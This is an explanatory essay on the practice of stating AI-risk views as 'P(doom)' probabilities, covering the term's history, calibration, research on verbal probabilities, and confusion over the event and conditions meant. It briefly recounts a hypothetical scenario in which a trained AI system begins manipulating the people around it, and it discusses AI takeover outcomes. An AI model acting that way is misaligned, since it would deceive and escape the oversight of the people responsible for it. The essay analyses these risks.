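# Costs of forcing alignment researchers to express disagreements as probabilities

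## How alignment researchers came to argue in probabilities

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. They worry most about systems more capable than people, because such a system might resist correction and do permanent harm if it had the wrong goals.

They disagree widely about how likely such an outcome is, and they customarily express the disagreement as probabilities. P(doom) is the nickname for a person's own estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity. Most speakers mean an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, but the exact event varies from speaker to speaker. Estimates range from below 0.01%, given in 2024 by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, to above 99.9%, given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

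Researchers also disagree about whether to give probabilities at all. Some volunteer a number because working it out helps them think, others give one only when pressed, and a few refuse. An objection to numbers given under pressure from an interviewer may not apply to those that researchers worked out and chose to publish.

### Credence, calibration and conditional probability

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose you have lost your keys and think there is a 70% chance that they are in your coat. The keys are either there or not, so the 70% describes your information about them, and it will change when you check a pocket. P(doom) is a person's credence that catastrophe will happen, not that it is inevitable. According to the explainer *What is "p(doom)"?*, someone who gives 20% does not mean that doom has happened in 20% of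 some set of past cases.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. If a weather forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, and it rains on about seventy of them, she is well calibrated at 70%. Judging her calibration takes many forecasts, because a single wet day after a 70% forecast shows very little about it.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. Say you think you have a 50% chance of missing your flight if there is a traffic jam, and a 5% chance if the road is clear. In the usual notation, where the upright bar means "given":

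P(miss | jam) = 0.50 and P(miss | clear) = 0.05

If you think a traffic jam is 20% likely, and that you have a 50% chance of missing your flight with a jam and a 5% chance without one, your overall chance of missing it is 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14, or 14%. A friend who hears only "14%" can't work out those three estimates. Someone who is certain of a jam, but has left early enough to probably catch the flight anyway, could give the same figure.

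### Where the term came from

The earliest known user of the term "p(doom)" was the programmer Tim Tyler, a sceptic. He used it on 25 May 2009 in a comment on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. Tyler wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and suspected it was because doom sells. His example was the astronomer Martin Rees, whose book *Our Final Century* had drawn attention by putting the probability of doom at 0.5.

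Tyler returned to the subject in 2010, advising anyone interested in "p(DOOM)" not to consult an organisation that wants donations to save the world. He meant the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argued that the people with the highest estimates found such organisations, which then try to grow. Donors give in proportion to how large the danger looks to them, so the staff have a lasting reason to promote a high number. One participant in these early threads, when the term was still new, agreed about the bias and added that humanity is too ignorant to get a good, stable probability for a question this large.

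The next known use came in an exchange that MIRI dates to 6–14 November 2021. It was the last in a series of long written conversations that MIRI had arranged between researchers who disagreed about alignment. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) records the exchange between Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter summarising alignment research, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder and the field's best-known pessimist. It appeared on LessWrong on 28 February 2022, the date listed in the closing discussion thread, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022).

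The term "p(doom)" appears in the log almost in passing. On 6 November, at Shah's request, Yudkowsky described a disaster in concrete steps: researchers train a system on video games, text and computer puzzles, its planning ability crosses a threshold, and it starts trying to manipulate the people around it. Shah replied that he could see how this led to existential catastrophe if the programmers ignored the early warning sign. He added that whether they would ignore it was "potentially cruxy for p(doom)", though it didn't feel like the main issue. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about the larger dispute. Shah gave no figure for p(doom), but used the term to name the thing in dispute so that he could say which sub-questions mattered. Elsewhere in the log he explained his relative optimism in words, writing that certain safety approaches seemed "non-trivially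 probable" to work.

A LessWrong reader who later searched for the term found nothing between Tyler's 2010 comment and Shah's remark. Shah may have coined it independently, or he may have written down a term that people around him were already using in speech. The habit of stating beliefs as probabilities was certainly older than 2021. According to *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a LessWrong post about the term, P(doom) grew out of a culture that puts probabilities on things in general. Some of that culture's reasoning appears in the 2021 conversations, where Richard Ngo, another participant, explained that he asked for advance predictions for the same reason that people ask each other to bet, which is that it helps separate real predictions from explanations made up afterwards.

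On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky published an essay that many readers connect with the term. In it he announced, mostly seriously, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, so people should aim to help it die with slightly more dignity, which he measured in log odds of survival. Odds are the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1 and a 0.1% chance is odds of 1 to 999. Log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 2, they rise by one unit, or one bit, whenever the odds double. On this scale, raising humanity's chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% is worth about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%.

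The LessWrong user Orthonormal later told Yudkowsky that P(doom) was a predictable outgrowth of this essay. Yudkowsky replied that he had written about fighting for *changes* in log odds and had at no point tried to give an absolute number. He gave no specific figure, but he had written that doubling humanity's chances "will only take them from 0% to 0%", so few readers can have missed roughly what he thought the number was. A commenter under *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* remembered people in the San Francisco Bay Area asking about P(doom), "annoyingly and unproductively", before the essay came out, so the essay was not the origin.

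The launch of OpenAI's ChatGPT in November 2022 brought the term P(doom) to outsiders. The following spring the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) reports that asking people for their P(doom) then became almost common inside Silicon Valley and even beyond it. Fast Company explained the term to its readers in July 2023, and The New York Times presented it as a grim new metric in December. By early 2024 people were using it to open conversations at Bay Area dinner parties. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission and had no part in alignment research, put her P(doom) at about 15%.

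Prominent researchers still give probabilities. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. In October Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Safety Institute, gave 50% if somebody builds superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Public lists of P(doom) figures put both numbers in one column, although the two men were answering different questions.

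### What "forcing" means in practice

Nobody can make a researcher produce a number. What people can do is make it awkward or costly not to.

Interviewers ask for probabilities most visibly. Liron Shapira, who hosts the interview show *Doom Debates*, has made "What's your P(doom)?" a recurring segment and the show's tagline. Some guests question whether such a probability makes sense, and Shapira has written that these guests "derail". He presses for a number because, he argues, even a crude answer separates people who consider catastrophe a real possibility from people who put it at something like 0.1%. He finds that people's views on policy often follow from which group they are in.

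Pressure from a questionnaire is quieter. If the answer field accepts only a number, a respondent who has a detailed view and no number must make one up or skip the item, and a reader of the results cannot tell an invented number from a considered one. (The shorthand has spread to surveys of AI researchers as well: one finding in *2022 AI Expert Survey Results* has the heading "Explicit P(doom)=5-10%".)

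Community norms also play a part, though they are harder to pin down. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King (2024) called the term a shibboleth, a word by which members of a group recognise each other, and complained that many people had begun using a high number to signal membership. A commenter beneath his essay agreed, writing that people were "pressuring others to calculate a value". Another participant replied that this commenter did not understand how probability works. People who decline to give a number can also look evasive. One defender of the question, writing on LessWrong, contrasted stating a credence plainly with "retreating to defensive vagueness", and a commenter under *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* thought it would be "crazy" never to give a bottom-line estimate when discussing the risk of an AI takeover. People who do give a number may still be dismissed. A different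 commenter there observed that people with a low P(doom) will often say that the right response to someone with a high one is to ignore them, and vice versa.

These anecdotes show that some people feel pressed to give probabilities and that others think the pressure is justified, but nobody in these exchanges counted how often researchers gave figures they would rather have withheld. Researchers also often give probabilities voluntarily. In April 2023, for example, Paul Christiano, who later headed research at the US AI Safety Institute, published his own breakdown, with separate probabilities for outcomes he had defined himself.

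Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind who studies the inner workings of neural networks, wrote that he generally hates being asked for his P(doom) and that he had declined to give it to an interviewer. He gave two reasons: he was not particularly confident in his answer, and the social norm of asking for "off-the-cuff numbers" gives people the false impression that such numbers matter more than they do. The second reason would apply even to a researcher who was confident in their estimate.

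### Yudkowsky's five objections

Yudkowsky objects to the use of p(doom), although he founded MIRI, wrote the essay about log odds, and appears on public lists with a figure above 95%. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* gives the full text of his complaint. The person who posted it on LessWrong did so partly to correct the record, having long assumed that Yudkowsky had more or less coined the concept and suspecting that others assumed the same.

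The complaint first appeared as a thread on X. Yudkowsky wrote that he had spent two decades yelling at people nearby to stop trading "AI timelines" (guesses at when human-level AI will arrive) at parties. Just as they seemed to have listened, people began trading P(doom) instead, which he thought filled the same psychological role. He would rather they ask which policy would prevent extinction. He had doubted numbers of this sort since at least 2008, when he published the essay *When (Not) To Use Probabilities*. In the thread he gave five objections.

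1. The number ignores what people do. A useful figure would be conditional on action.
2. People with the same number may have wildly different models of how events will unfold.
3. The underlying intuitions are rough log odds at best, and a mind that forces itself to express them as a number may do itself violence. Yudkowsky says he does not force his own mind to think in those terms.
4. Most people lack the elementary training, in calibration and in prediction markets (where traders bet on future events), that they would need to express the number meaningfully, and others demand it from them anyway.
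5. In social life the number works as a badge, "some sort of weird astrological sign", and this does not help anyone think without pressure about the factual questions that ought to come first, with a guess about the future only at the very end.

The fourth objection is explicitly about demands for numbers. The third, that putting numbers on a subject makes it harder to think about, applies even to someone who picks a number alone and unasked. One reader of the post challenged the third objection, having often seen Yudkowsky make it but never seen a longer defence of it. The reader wanted an argument that addressed the obvious benefits of using numbers, including greater clarity and the chance to check several numbers for consistency, and for the time being thought that the benefits were larger than the harm.

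## What a stated probability adds to a disagreement

Clarity is the longest-studied benefit of stating a probability, because intelligence agencies struggled with vague words decades before the current debates about AI. In March 1951, US intelligence officers advised the government that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked one of them, Sherman Kent, what odds they had in mind. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who, like his staff, had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

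Those two officers had signed the same sentence, but their odds differed by a factor of 16. Kent wrote that this shook him more than the failure to make the meaning clear to the reader. The board had argued over the text in words, so its members had no way to notice that they disagreed.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes the same kind of vagueness ten years later. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave a landing by Cuban exiles about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro, but in writing they told President John F. Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report thought people would understand this as "not too good". Kennedy thought the odds were favourable, and the Bay of Pigs invasion went ahead.

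### How far readings spread

Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, reviewed 33 studies of laypeople. In most of them, researchers asked what number a phrase brought to mind. The individual readings in the last column come from the four studies that reported them.

| Phrase | Pooled average | Lowest and highest study average | Lowest and highest individual reading |
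| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| rare | 10% | 7–21% | 0–80% |
| unlikely | 18% | 13–27% | 0–85% |
| common | 59% | 34–71% | 10–100% |
| probable | 70% | 66–74% | 20–100% |

The average reading of "probable" varies little between studies, but individual readings range from 20% to 100%. This may be why people disagree about how poorly words convey probabilities. David Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey that accompanied Kent's essay, found general agreement on "probable" and much disagreement elsewhere. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that people read five common expressions, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", similarly enough to support a standard scale. One of the five is "possible", for which *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) gives a range of 17% to 89%. Averages are a reasonable guide when writing for a large audience, but two researchers in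 an argument each need to know what the other means.

Publishing a scale that defines words like "likely" helps less than you might expect. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "likely" as above 66% and "unlikely" as below 33%. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues showed people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the authors meant. The average best estimate was 54% for "likely" and 44% for "unlikely", although two-thirds of participants had access to the scale. In another of their surveys, participants clicked the link to the scale only one time in eight.

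Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar experiment with 924 people, using sentences from US intelligence reports. Each participant gave a lowest, best and highest figure for what the report writers meant, and the researchers measured how far that range overlapped with the official one. The overlap averaged 32% with words alone, 39% when a table of the official ranges was one click away, and 66% when the numbers appeared in brackets after the phrase.

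Describing a terrible event as "unlikely" can make its probability sound lower than it is. Kent noticed that an analyst who gives something important a 30% chance can correctly call it "improbable", but will sound much more dismissive than intended. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* cites research in which people most often used "unlikely" and "improbable" for outcomes that never happen. A researcher who thinks there is a 30% chance of human extinction could honestly call extinction unlikely, and many listeners would be reassured.

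### What rounding costs

Stating a probability in words makes it less precise for the listener, but a sceptic can reply that the belief was vague to begin with. In a standard intelligence textbook, Mark Lowenthal asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction", and answered that the analyst is relying on gut feeling either way.

Friedman and colleagues tested this with data from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The volunteers answered in percentages, so the researchers could later round the answers and measure how much accuracy was lost.

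They measured accuracy with the Brier score, a scoring rule (a formula for grading probability forecasts once the outcomes are known). For a yes-or-no question, the score is (p − x)², where p is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't.

They then replaced each forecast with the midpoint of a broader category. Phrases like "we assess" suggest only that a claim is more likely true than false, so they give two categories, with midpoints of 25% and 75%. Low, moderate and high confidence give three categories, and the official lists of probability phrases give seven. The table shows how much worse the average Brier score became with equal-sized categories.

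| Forecasters | Seven categories | Three categories | Two categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |
| Everyone | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |

Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accuracy in such tournaments; the project gave the title to its top 2% each year. Their losses from rounding look absurdly large because their original scores were so good. Someone who gives 97% to an event that happens scores 0.0009. Rounded to 75%, the same forecast scores 0.0625, which is nearly seventy times worse but still decent. With two categories, the median loss for superforecasters was a less extreme 142%.

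For everyone else, seven categories were nearly enough. The average loss of 1.9% was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and a revised official list with unequal categories led to a small but consistent loss of 0.7%. The study is good evidence against "we assess" and "moderate confidence", but much weaker evidence against a well-designed list of seven phrases if readers know the limits of each category. Wintle and colleagues found that readers usually don't know these limits.

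The losses from rounding also depended on how close a forecast was to 0% or 100%. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events, a claim relevant to estimates of the chance of extinction, but only the best forecasters clearly showed this pattern. Rounding made superforecasters' estimates near 50% only about 2% worse on average, but made those in the lowest and highest sevenths of the scale 86% worse. For forecasters as a whole, rounding made scores at the extremes slightly worse on average but slightly better at the median. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the median improved by 7.5%, so many people who gave very high or very low figures would have scored better with vaguer ones.

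### From North Korea to extinction

The average forecast in the tournament came 76 days before its question closed. Friedman and colleagues found that precision helped at both short and long range within the tournament, but they say their data cannot show whether it helps in forecasts several years ahead. The volunteers also answered many questions and eventually saw how they had done, whereas nobody can practise forecasting human extinction this way. Whether anyone can score a P(doom) at all is a separate dispute.

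A probability for an AI catastrophe could be meaningful even though one has never happened. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) discuss the old doubt that unique events can have probabilities, and the reply that every event is unique in some way. Whether the probability is meaningful depends on the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new case is. No earlier event was quite like Bashar al-Assad losing power in Syria, but a forecaster could look at what had happened to other embattled rulers. Researchers disagree about which past cases are relevant to advanced AI, so the tournament gives little reason to think that the difference between a 20% and a 30% P(doom) is meaningful.

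The gain in clarity transfers more easily to alignment research because it doesn't depend on anyone being right. If one researcher means 5% and another means 60%, stating the numbers lets each learn what the other believes, even if neither number is a good forecast.

### Checking numbers against each other and against a threshold

Numbers can also contradict each other in ways that are easy to see. Suppose a researcher gives a 50% chance that AI will outperform people at nearly every job within ten years, a 40% chance of catastrophe if it does, and a 10% chance of catastrophe overall. The first two figures already imply at least

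0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20

so at least one of the three has to change. In words, the same views would be that such AI is about as likely as not, that it would be seriously dangerous, and that catastrophe is nonetheless unlikely. Most people would let that pass.

Such contradictions are common. According to the review *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, people's intuitive probabilities often break basic rules, such as the rule that two things together can't be more likely than either one alone. Estimates that split the risk into steps, such as the one by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, are appealing partly because they can expose these contradictions. Asking for P(doom) alone can't do this, because there would be no other figure to check it against. Even when a contradiction is exposed, it doesn't show which figure is wrong. Someone who made up all three can make them consistent by changing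 whichever they care about least.

The other practical use of a stated probability is to compare it with a threshold for acting. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it pays for itself on average when the probability of the loss is above C/L. Spending £50 to prevent a £5,000 flood makes sense if the chance of a flood is above 1%. A plumber who says only that a flood is "unlikely" hasn't helped you decide, because the word could mean a chance above or below 1%. Friedman and colleagues argue more generally that nobody can coherently support a high-stakes decision without believing that its chance of success is large enough, so people who refuse to state a probability are still relying on one.

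Regulators sometimes write the threshold down. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who campaigns for limits on AI, often cites nuclear power, where he says a company can't start building a reactor until it has calculated that the reactor will melt down less than once in 10,000 years. If the acceptable risk from AI were anywhere near that low, a P(doom) of 10% and one of 60% would call for the same decision. A forecaster commenting on LessWrong suspected as much, and wondered why they should work out their own figure once it was high enough that they couldn't leave the problem to others. They kept tracking it anyway, and seeing it rise from 70% to 80% had made them think harder about whether they were doing the most useful work they could.

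### The one-bit defence

Polite or cheerful conversation can hide an enormous disagreement. Another LessWrong commenter described meeting AI safety researchers who seemed upbeat enough to pass for optimists, though some of them expected everyone to die. Asking them how high the risk is doesn't help much, because they say "high", and a climate scientist would say the same about climate change. Asking for their P(doom) usually reveals how likely they think the worst outcome is, even if they first complain about the term.

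Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate that Doom Debates released on 21 November 2025, is a good example. Tegmark wanted to ban superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely. Dean Ball, who had helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposed the ban. They argued for more than an hour about drug regulators, sandwich shops and liability law. Ball said early on that the dangers Tegmark feared were not impossible, and added, "I just place a lower probability on them." Tegmark repeatedly found points of agreement.

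Then Shapira asked for their numbers. Ball put the chance of AI taking over the world and killing large numbers of people below 1%, at "0.01% or something like that". Tegmark said it was over 90% likely that humans would lose control if AI remained unregulated. They were estimating different outcomes, but Ball also thought it unrealistic that a company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the US government. Before they gave numbers, a listener could have taken "a lower probability" to mean 20%.

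Shapira has since defended his question on LessWrong by citing the pair, whose estimates he summarises as above 90% and below 0.1%. He concedes that if everyone agreed the chance was between 10% and 90%, debating whether 30% or 70% was the better answer would waste time. But more than a third of his guests don't accept that range. He thinks the question may yield only about one bit of useful information, but he considers that bit important.

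The arithmetic supports him. One bit is what you learn from a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely beforehand. If a third of guests fall outside the range, learning whether a particular guest does gives you 0.92 bits on average. If only 5% fall outside it, the same question gives you 0.29. By this measure, you learn much less from asking for P(doom) at a gathering of alignment researchers who mostly share the same broad worries than on a show with varied guests.

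Shapira thinks policy views follow from P(doom), so he predicts that Tegmark and Ball would propose similar policies if both put it at 25% or 40%. The debate is mixed evidence for this. Several of Ball's objections would still apply if he thought doom was much more likely: a law would have to define superintelligence, regulators would block useful systems to protect jobs, and a licensing regime could help a small group seize power. But Ball also said he wouldn't worry much about the outcome if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. Tegmark said he would be happy to start with a light requirement that companies show their system won't overthrow the government. They were closer on policy than you would expect from their numbers. In another episode, Shapira himself discussed policies that make sense at every level of P(doom).

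A LessWrong post written in partial defence of the term makes a similar case from private conversation. The author would explain the basic situation to an employee of a leading AI company who gave a figure below 1%, but with one who gave 80% would go straight to discussing what someone in that job ought to do. The author thinks the number is not very useful between two people who already know the arguments, and would rather they talked about how the world might survive. The author's own figure is about 80%, which the author admits is badly calibrated, but calibration doesn't matter if the aim is to get someone to explain their reasons.

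This works as long as the explanation follows. But the post dismisses low figures too quickly. It treats an answer below 1% from such an employee as a sign that the person probably doesn't know the arguments, or is "maybe dumb in some ways". Ball, however, gave a figure far below 1% after discussing the arguments in detail for an hour.

### A range or a point

Neither defence needs an exact number. Shapira's cut-offs are 10% and 90%, the post's examples are 1% and 80%, and neither author would act differently if told 34% instead of 40%. The tournament data also support rough estimates. On the average question, forecasters as a group could use about six categories of probability. Individual superforecasters could use about eleven, and forecasters of average skill only three or four. Kent began with eleven categories and cut them to five because he thought the evidence could not support such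 sharp distinctions and no reader would notice them. His five included margins, such as "about 75%, give or take about 12%".

Equal steps work badly for P(doom), however. Liam Robins, a student who had published a figure of 3.38%, roughly doubled it during an episode of *Doom Debates*, which suggests that the decimal places meant little. But Shapira pointed out that a move from 3% to 8% is large in terms of odds. It nearly triples them, as a move from 50% to 74% would. Ball's two answers, "sub 1%" and 0.01%, may be a hundredfold apart, and a threshold as strict as the one for reactors could fall between them. It would be better to offer narrower ranges near zero, perhaps below 0.1%, 0.1–1%, 1–10%, 10–90% and above 90%. Unfortunately, precise figures from ordinary forecasters were also least reliable at the extremes.

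A range is easier to give honestly than a point, but it still assumes that the person has some odds to report. Although Kent loved numbers, he wanted analysts to call something important just "possible", without giving odds, when it was neither certain nor impossible and nobody could estimate its likelihood. Their superiors rarely let them. If analysts said that an estimate was impossible, he wrote, officials would ask what they were paid for, or threaten to get the figure from someone who knew less. His office once had to produce tables showing how a foreign country might divide a future stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. The analysts put warnings in the text and printed another in red across the tables, in case somebody separated them from the text.

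## Which event and which conditions the number refers to

Two people can only disagree about P(doom) if they are estimating the same thing, and often they aren't. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King lists four questions that the term can stand for, and thinks there are about ten more:

- How likely is AI to kill us within 5–10 years?
- How likely is AI to kill us within 80–200 years?
- If someone builds AGI (artificial general intelligence, which could do roughly any intellectual work a person can), how likely are we to die shortly afterwards?
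- If someone builds superintelligence, how likely are we to die shortly afterwards?

The answer to each question depends on different beliefs. Someone who doubts that language models can ever become AGI has a good reason to expect humanity to survive the next ten years, but that doubt has no bearing on what would happen if someone did build AGI.

The probability depends on the time span. If AI had a steady 1% chance of killing everyone each year, the total chance would be about 10% over ten years, 52% by the end of 2100 and 63% over a century. King believes the podcaster Lex Fridman means "ever", in which case the total chance approaches 100% for any steady risk, however small.

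Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said on *Doom Debates* that his P(doom) was about 12% and that he put human extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. A LessWrong user who disagreed with him gave a P(doom) of 60% and a 10% chance of extinction by 2050. They nearly agree about extinction by 2050, so their disagreement is about later extinction and whatever else counts as doom.

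Conditions can also make people look further apart than they are. Geoffrey Irving's 50% assumes that somebody builds superintelligence. Evan Hubinger's figure of over 10% is for extinction within a decade, whether or not anybody does. If both men mean extinction, and only superintelligence could cause it, then

P(extinction) = P(superintelligence) × P(extinction | superintelligence)

Someone who accepted Irving's 50% and gave superintelligence a 22% chance of arriving soon enough would put extinction within the decade at 11%, which is consistent with Hubinger's figure.

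### Dying, losing control and losing the future

All four of King's questions are about people dying, but many people use "doom" more broadly. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) uses P(doom) for any existential catastrophe that AI causes. PauseAI, a group campaigning to halt AI development, says in its *List of p(doom) values* that the term most often refers to AI taking over from humanity. But in *quick polls on agi doom*, an informal poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, about 80% of 21 respondents did not count humans only losing power as doom. The sample is too small to show which meaning is more common, but the respondents disagreed even though they had all sought out the subject.

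A commenter on King's essay imagined two people, Alice and Bob, who use "doom" differently. Alice expects AI to take power from humans, probably without killing them, and gives a P(doom) of 90%. Bob expects much the same, but he takes "doom" to mean extinction, so he says 5% and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice wrongly concludes that Bob expects humans to stay in charge. They agree about what will happen but never discuss their actual disagreement, which is whether that outcome would be acceptable.

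The narrowest definition of doom can produce strange answers. One critic of the term "P(doom)" has met people who accept that AI might kill 99.999% of humanity but put their P(doom) near zero because they expect it to keep a few thousand people alive.

A different problem with the broadest definition is that two researchers could agree on every fact about AI and still give very different figures because they disagree about ethics. Nathan Barnard's *Taboo P(doom)* describes a future in which everyone who is born lives a very good life, but humanity misses out on 99.99% of the value it could have created. That is a disaster for a total utilitarian, who thinks every extra happy life makes the world better, but a fairly good outcome on many other moral views. Barnard also points out that when two people give the same P(doom), one might be thinking of AI taking humans apart for their atoms and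 the other of a slow loss of influence in which nobody dies. These outcomes probably take different work to prevent.

Paul Christiano's April 2023 breakdown shows how much one person's probabilities for these outcomes can differ. He published this longer list to clarify some figures he had given on a podcast, which people had misinterpreted.

| Outcome | Christiano's estimate |
| --- | --- |
| AI takeover | 22% |
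| – by AI systems that humans built | 15% |
| – by smarter AI that those systems built later | 7% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| – because of a takeover | 11% |
| – for other reasons, such as more destructive wars | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete, and "most humans" to mean more than half. The 46% is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death without a takeover, and 15% for other mistakes, such as creating a permanent dystopia or "driving ourselves crazy". About a third of his largest figure therefore involves neither a takeover nor mass death.

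Christiano told readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33% one day and 66% the next. The gap between 20% and 22% therefore means nothing. But the 46% has to be larger than the other two, because it includes both. Someone could fairly report 15%, 20%, 22% or 46% as his P(doom). He advised people not to defer even to the 15%, the only estimate really related to his day job.

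### What two surveys asked

Survey designers can define the event in advance, so their figures should be easier to interpret. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked two questions of people working on long-term AI risk at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI (Bensinger, 2021, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*). Both were about how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". The first gave the cause as humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research, and the second as AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended. Neither question mentioned extinction or set a date.

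Of roughly 117 people, 44 (about 38%) replied. Their average answers were about 30% for too little research and 40% for AI not doing what its deployers intended, with medians of 20% and 30%. Some people's two answers differed much more. One person gave 20% and 90% because they thought safety research was only one of many things humanity needed to get right.

Bensinger added several explanatory notes to the questions, but respondents still interpreted the questions differently. One wasn't sure whether "drastically less" covered only a ruined future or also a wonderful one that could have been better, and answered 20% as a compromise. Another answered 56% to the question about deployers' intentions but said they would have answered 38% if they had taken the wording literally. A third answered 50% to the same question but thought their answer would drop to about 15% under the most plausible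 narrow reading.

The averages also depend on who replied. On the question about deployers' intentions, the five people who said they worked at MIRI averaged 80%, while those from the other named organisations averaged 28%. Bensinger warned that people's views may have affected whether they answered. Still, he learned something by comparing the replies with his prediction that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put a risk much like the one in his first question above 10%. Among respondents from those organisations, 58% did.

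A survey from August 2020 gives a cleaner comparison because the same people answered for different time spans and conditions. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The median chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10% with no time limit and 5% within the next 50 years. The 10% figure rose to 25% when respondents imagined that people sympathetic to a few movements, such as effective altruism, put no more money or work into AI safety and governance.

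### Same number, different advice

That last assumption is the one P(doom) most often leaves out. Suppose three researchers are thinking about whether governments should regulate AI strictly.

| Researcher | Chance of strong regulation | Risk with it | Risk without it | P(doom) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 50% | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Ben | 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Carla | 90% | 10% | 50% | 14% |

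Anna puts P(doom) at 10% with strong regulation and 50% without it, and she gives strong regulation a 50% chance, so her overall figure is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.30. Ben's figure is also 30%, but he thinks regulation makes no difference. A campaign that raised the chance of strong regulation from 50% to 60% would lower Anna's P(doom) to 26% and leave Ben's at 30%. Anna should therefore support the campaign, while Ben should put his effort into something else and, if regulation is costly, probably oppose the campaign.

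Carla agrees with Anna about what regulation would achieve, but she is nearly sure regulation will happen. Someone who heard only "14%" might assume she thinks the technology is fairly safe and needs little regulation. The critic who met the 99.999% people has also met people like Carla, whose P(doom) is low because they assume humanity isn't stupid enough to charge ahead.

Joep Meindertsma, who founded PauseAI, gives a P(doom) of 40%. According to the note beside his name on PauseAI's list, the 60% chance he gives to avoiding doom consists largely of "we can pause". His P(doom) would presumably be much higher if he had no hope of a pause.

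Adding a condition solves only part of the problem. Governments might regulate strictly only after an AI had done something terrifying, in which case the futures with strong regulation would be unusually dangerous, just as the patients on the strongest drugs are often the sickest. To give good advice, Anna needs to know the risk if governments chose to regulate and everything else stayed the same. Clarke and colleagues guarded against this problem by telling respondents to assume no other important changes in their imaginary world.

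The condition itself can be hard to define. Christiano put the chance of a takeover by human-built AI at 15%, and thought it would be about 50% if people made no effort to prevent it. But he wasn't sure that "no effort" made full sense, since companies would want their products to work properly anyway.

### The charge of fatalism

Some critics think that leaving out the condition on action misleads people as well as hiding information. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, calls the concept "badly misleading" because humanity can make choices that leave doom almost inevitable and others that make it extremely unlikely. He became frustrated with the term after routinely hearing people at AI companies use it fatalistically, as though their own decisions did not affect the outcome. The wording may encourage this because, as Barnard notes, "P(doom)"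 can sound like the probability that we are already doomed.

A prediction can also influence the event it predicts. One LessWrong essayist compares P(doom) to telling your wife that there is an 8% chance you will divorce within five years. She may take it as a sign that you aren't committed, which makes divorce more likely. Similarly, when the head of an AI company says that its rivals won't slow down, they can infer that the company doesn't plan to either.

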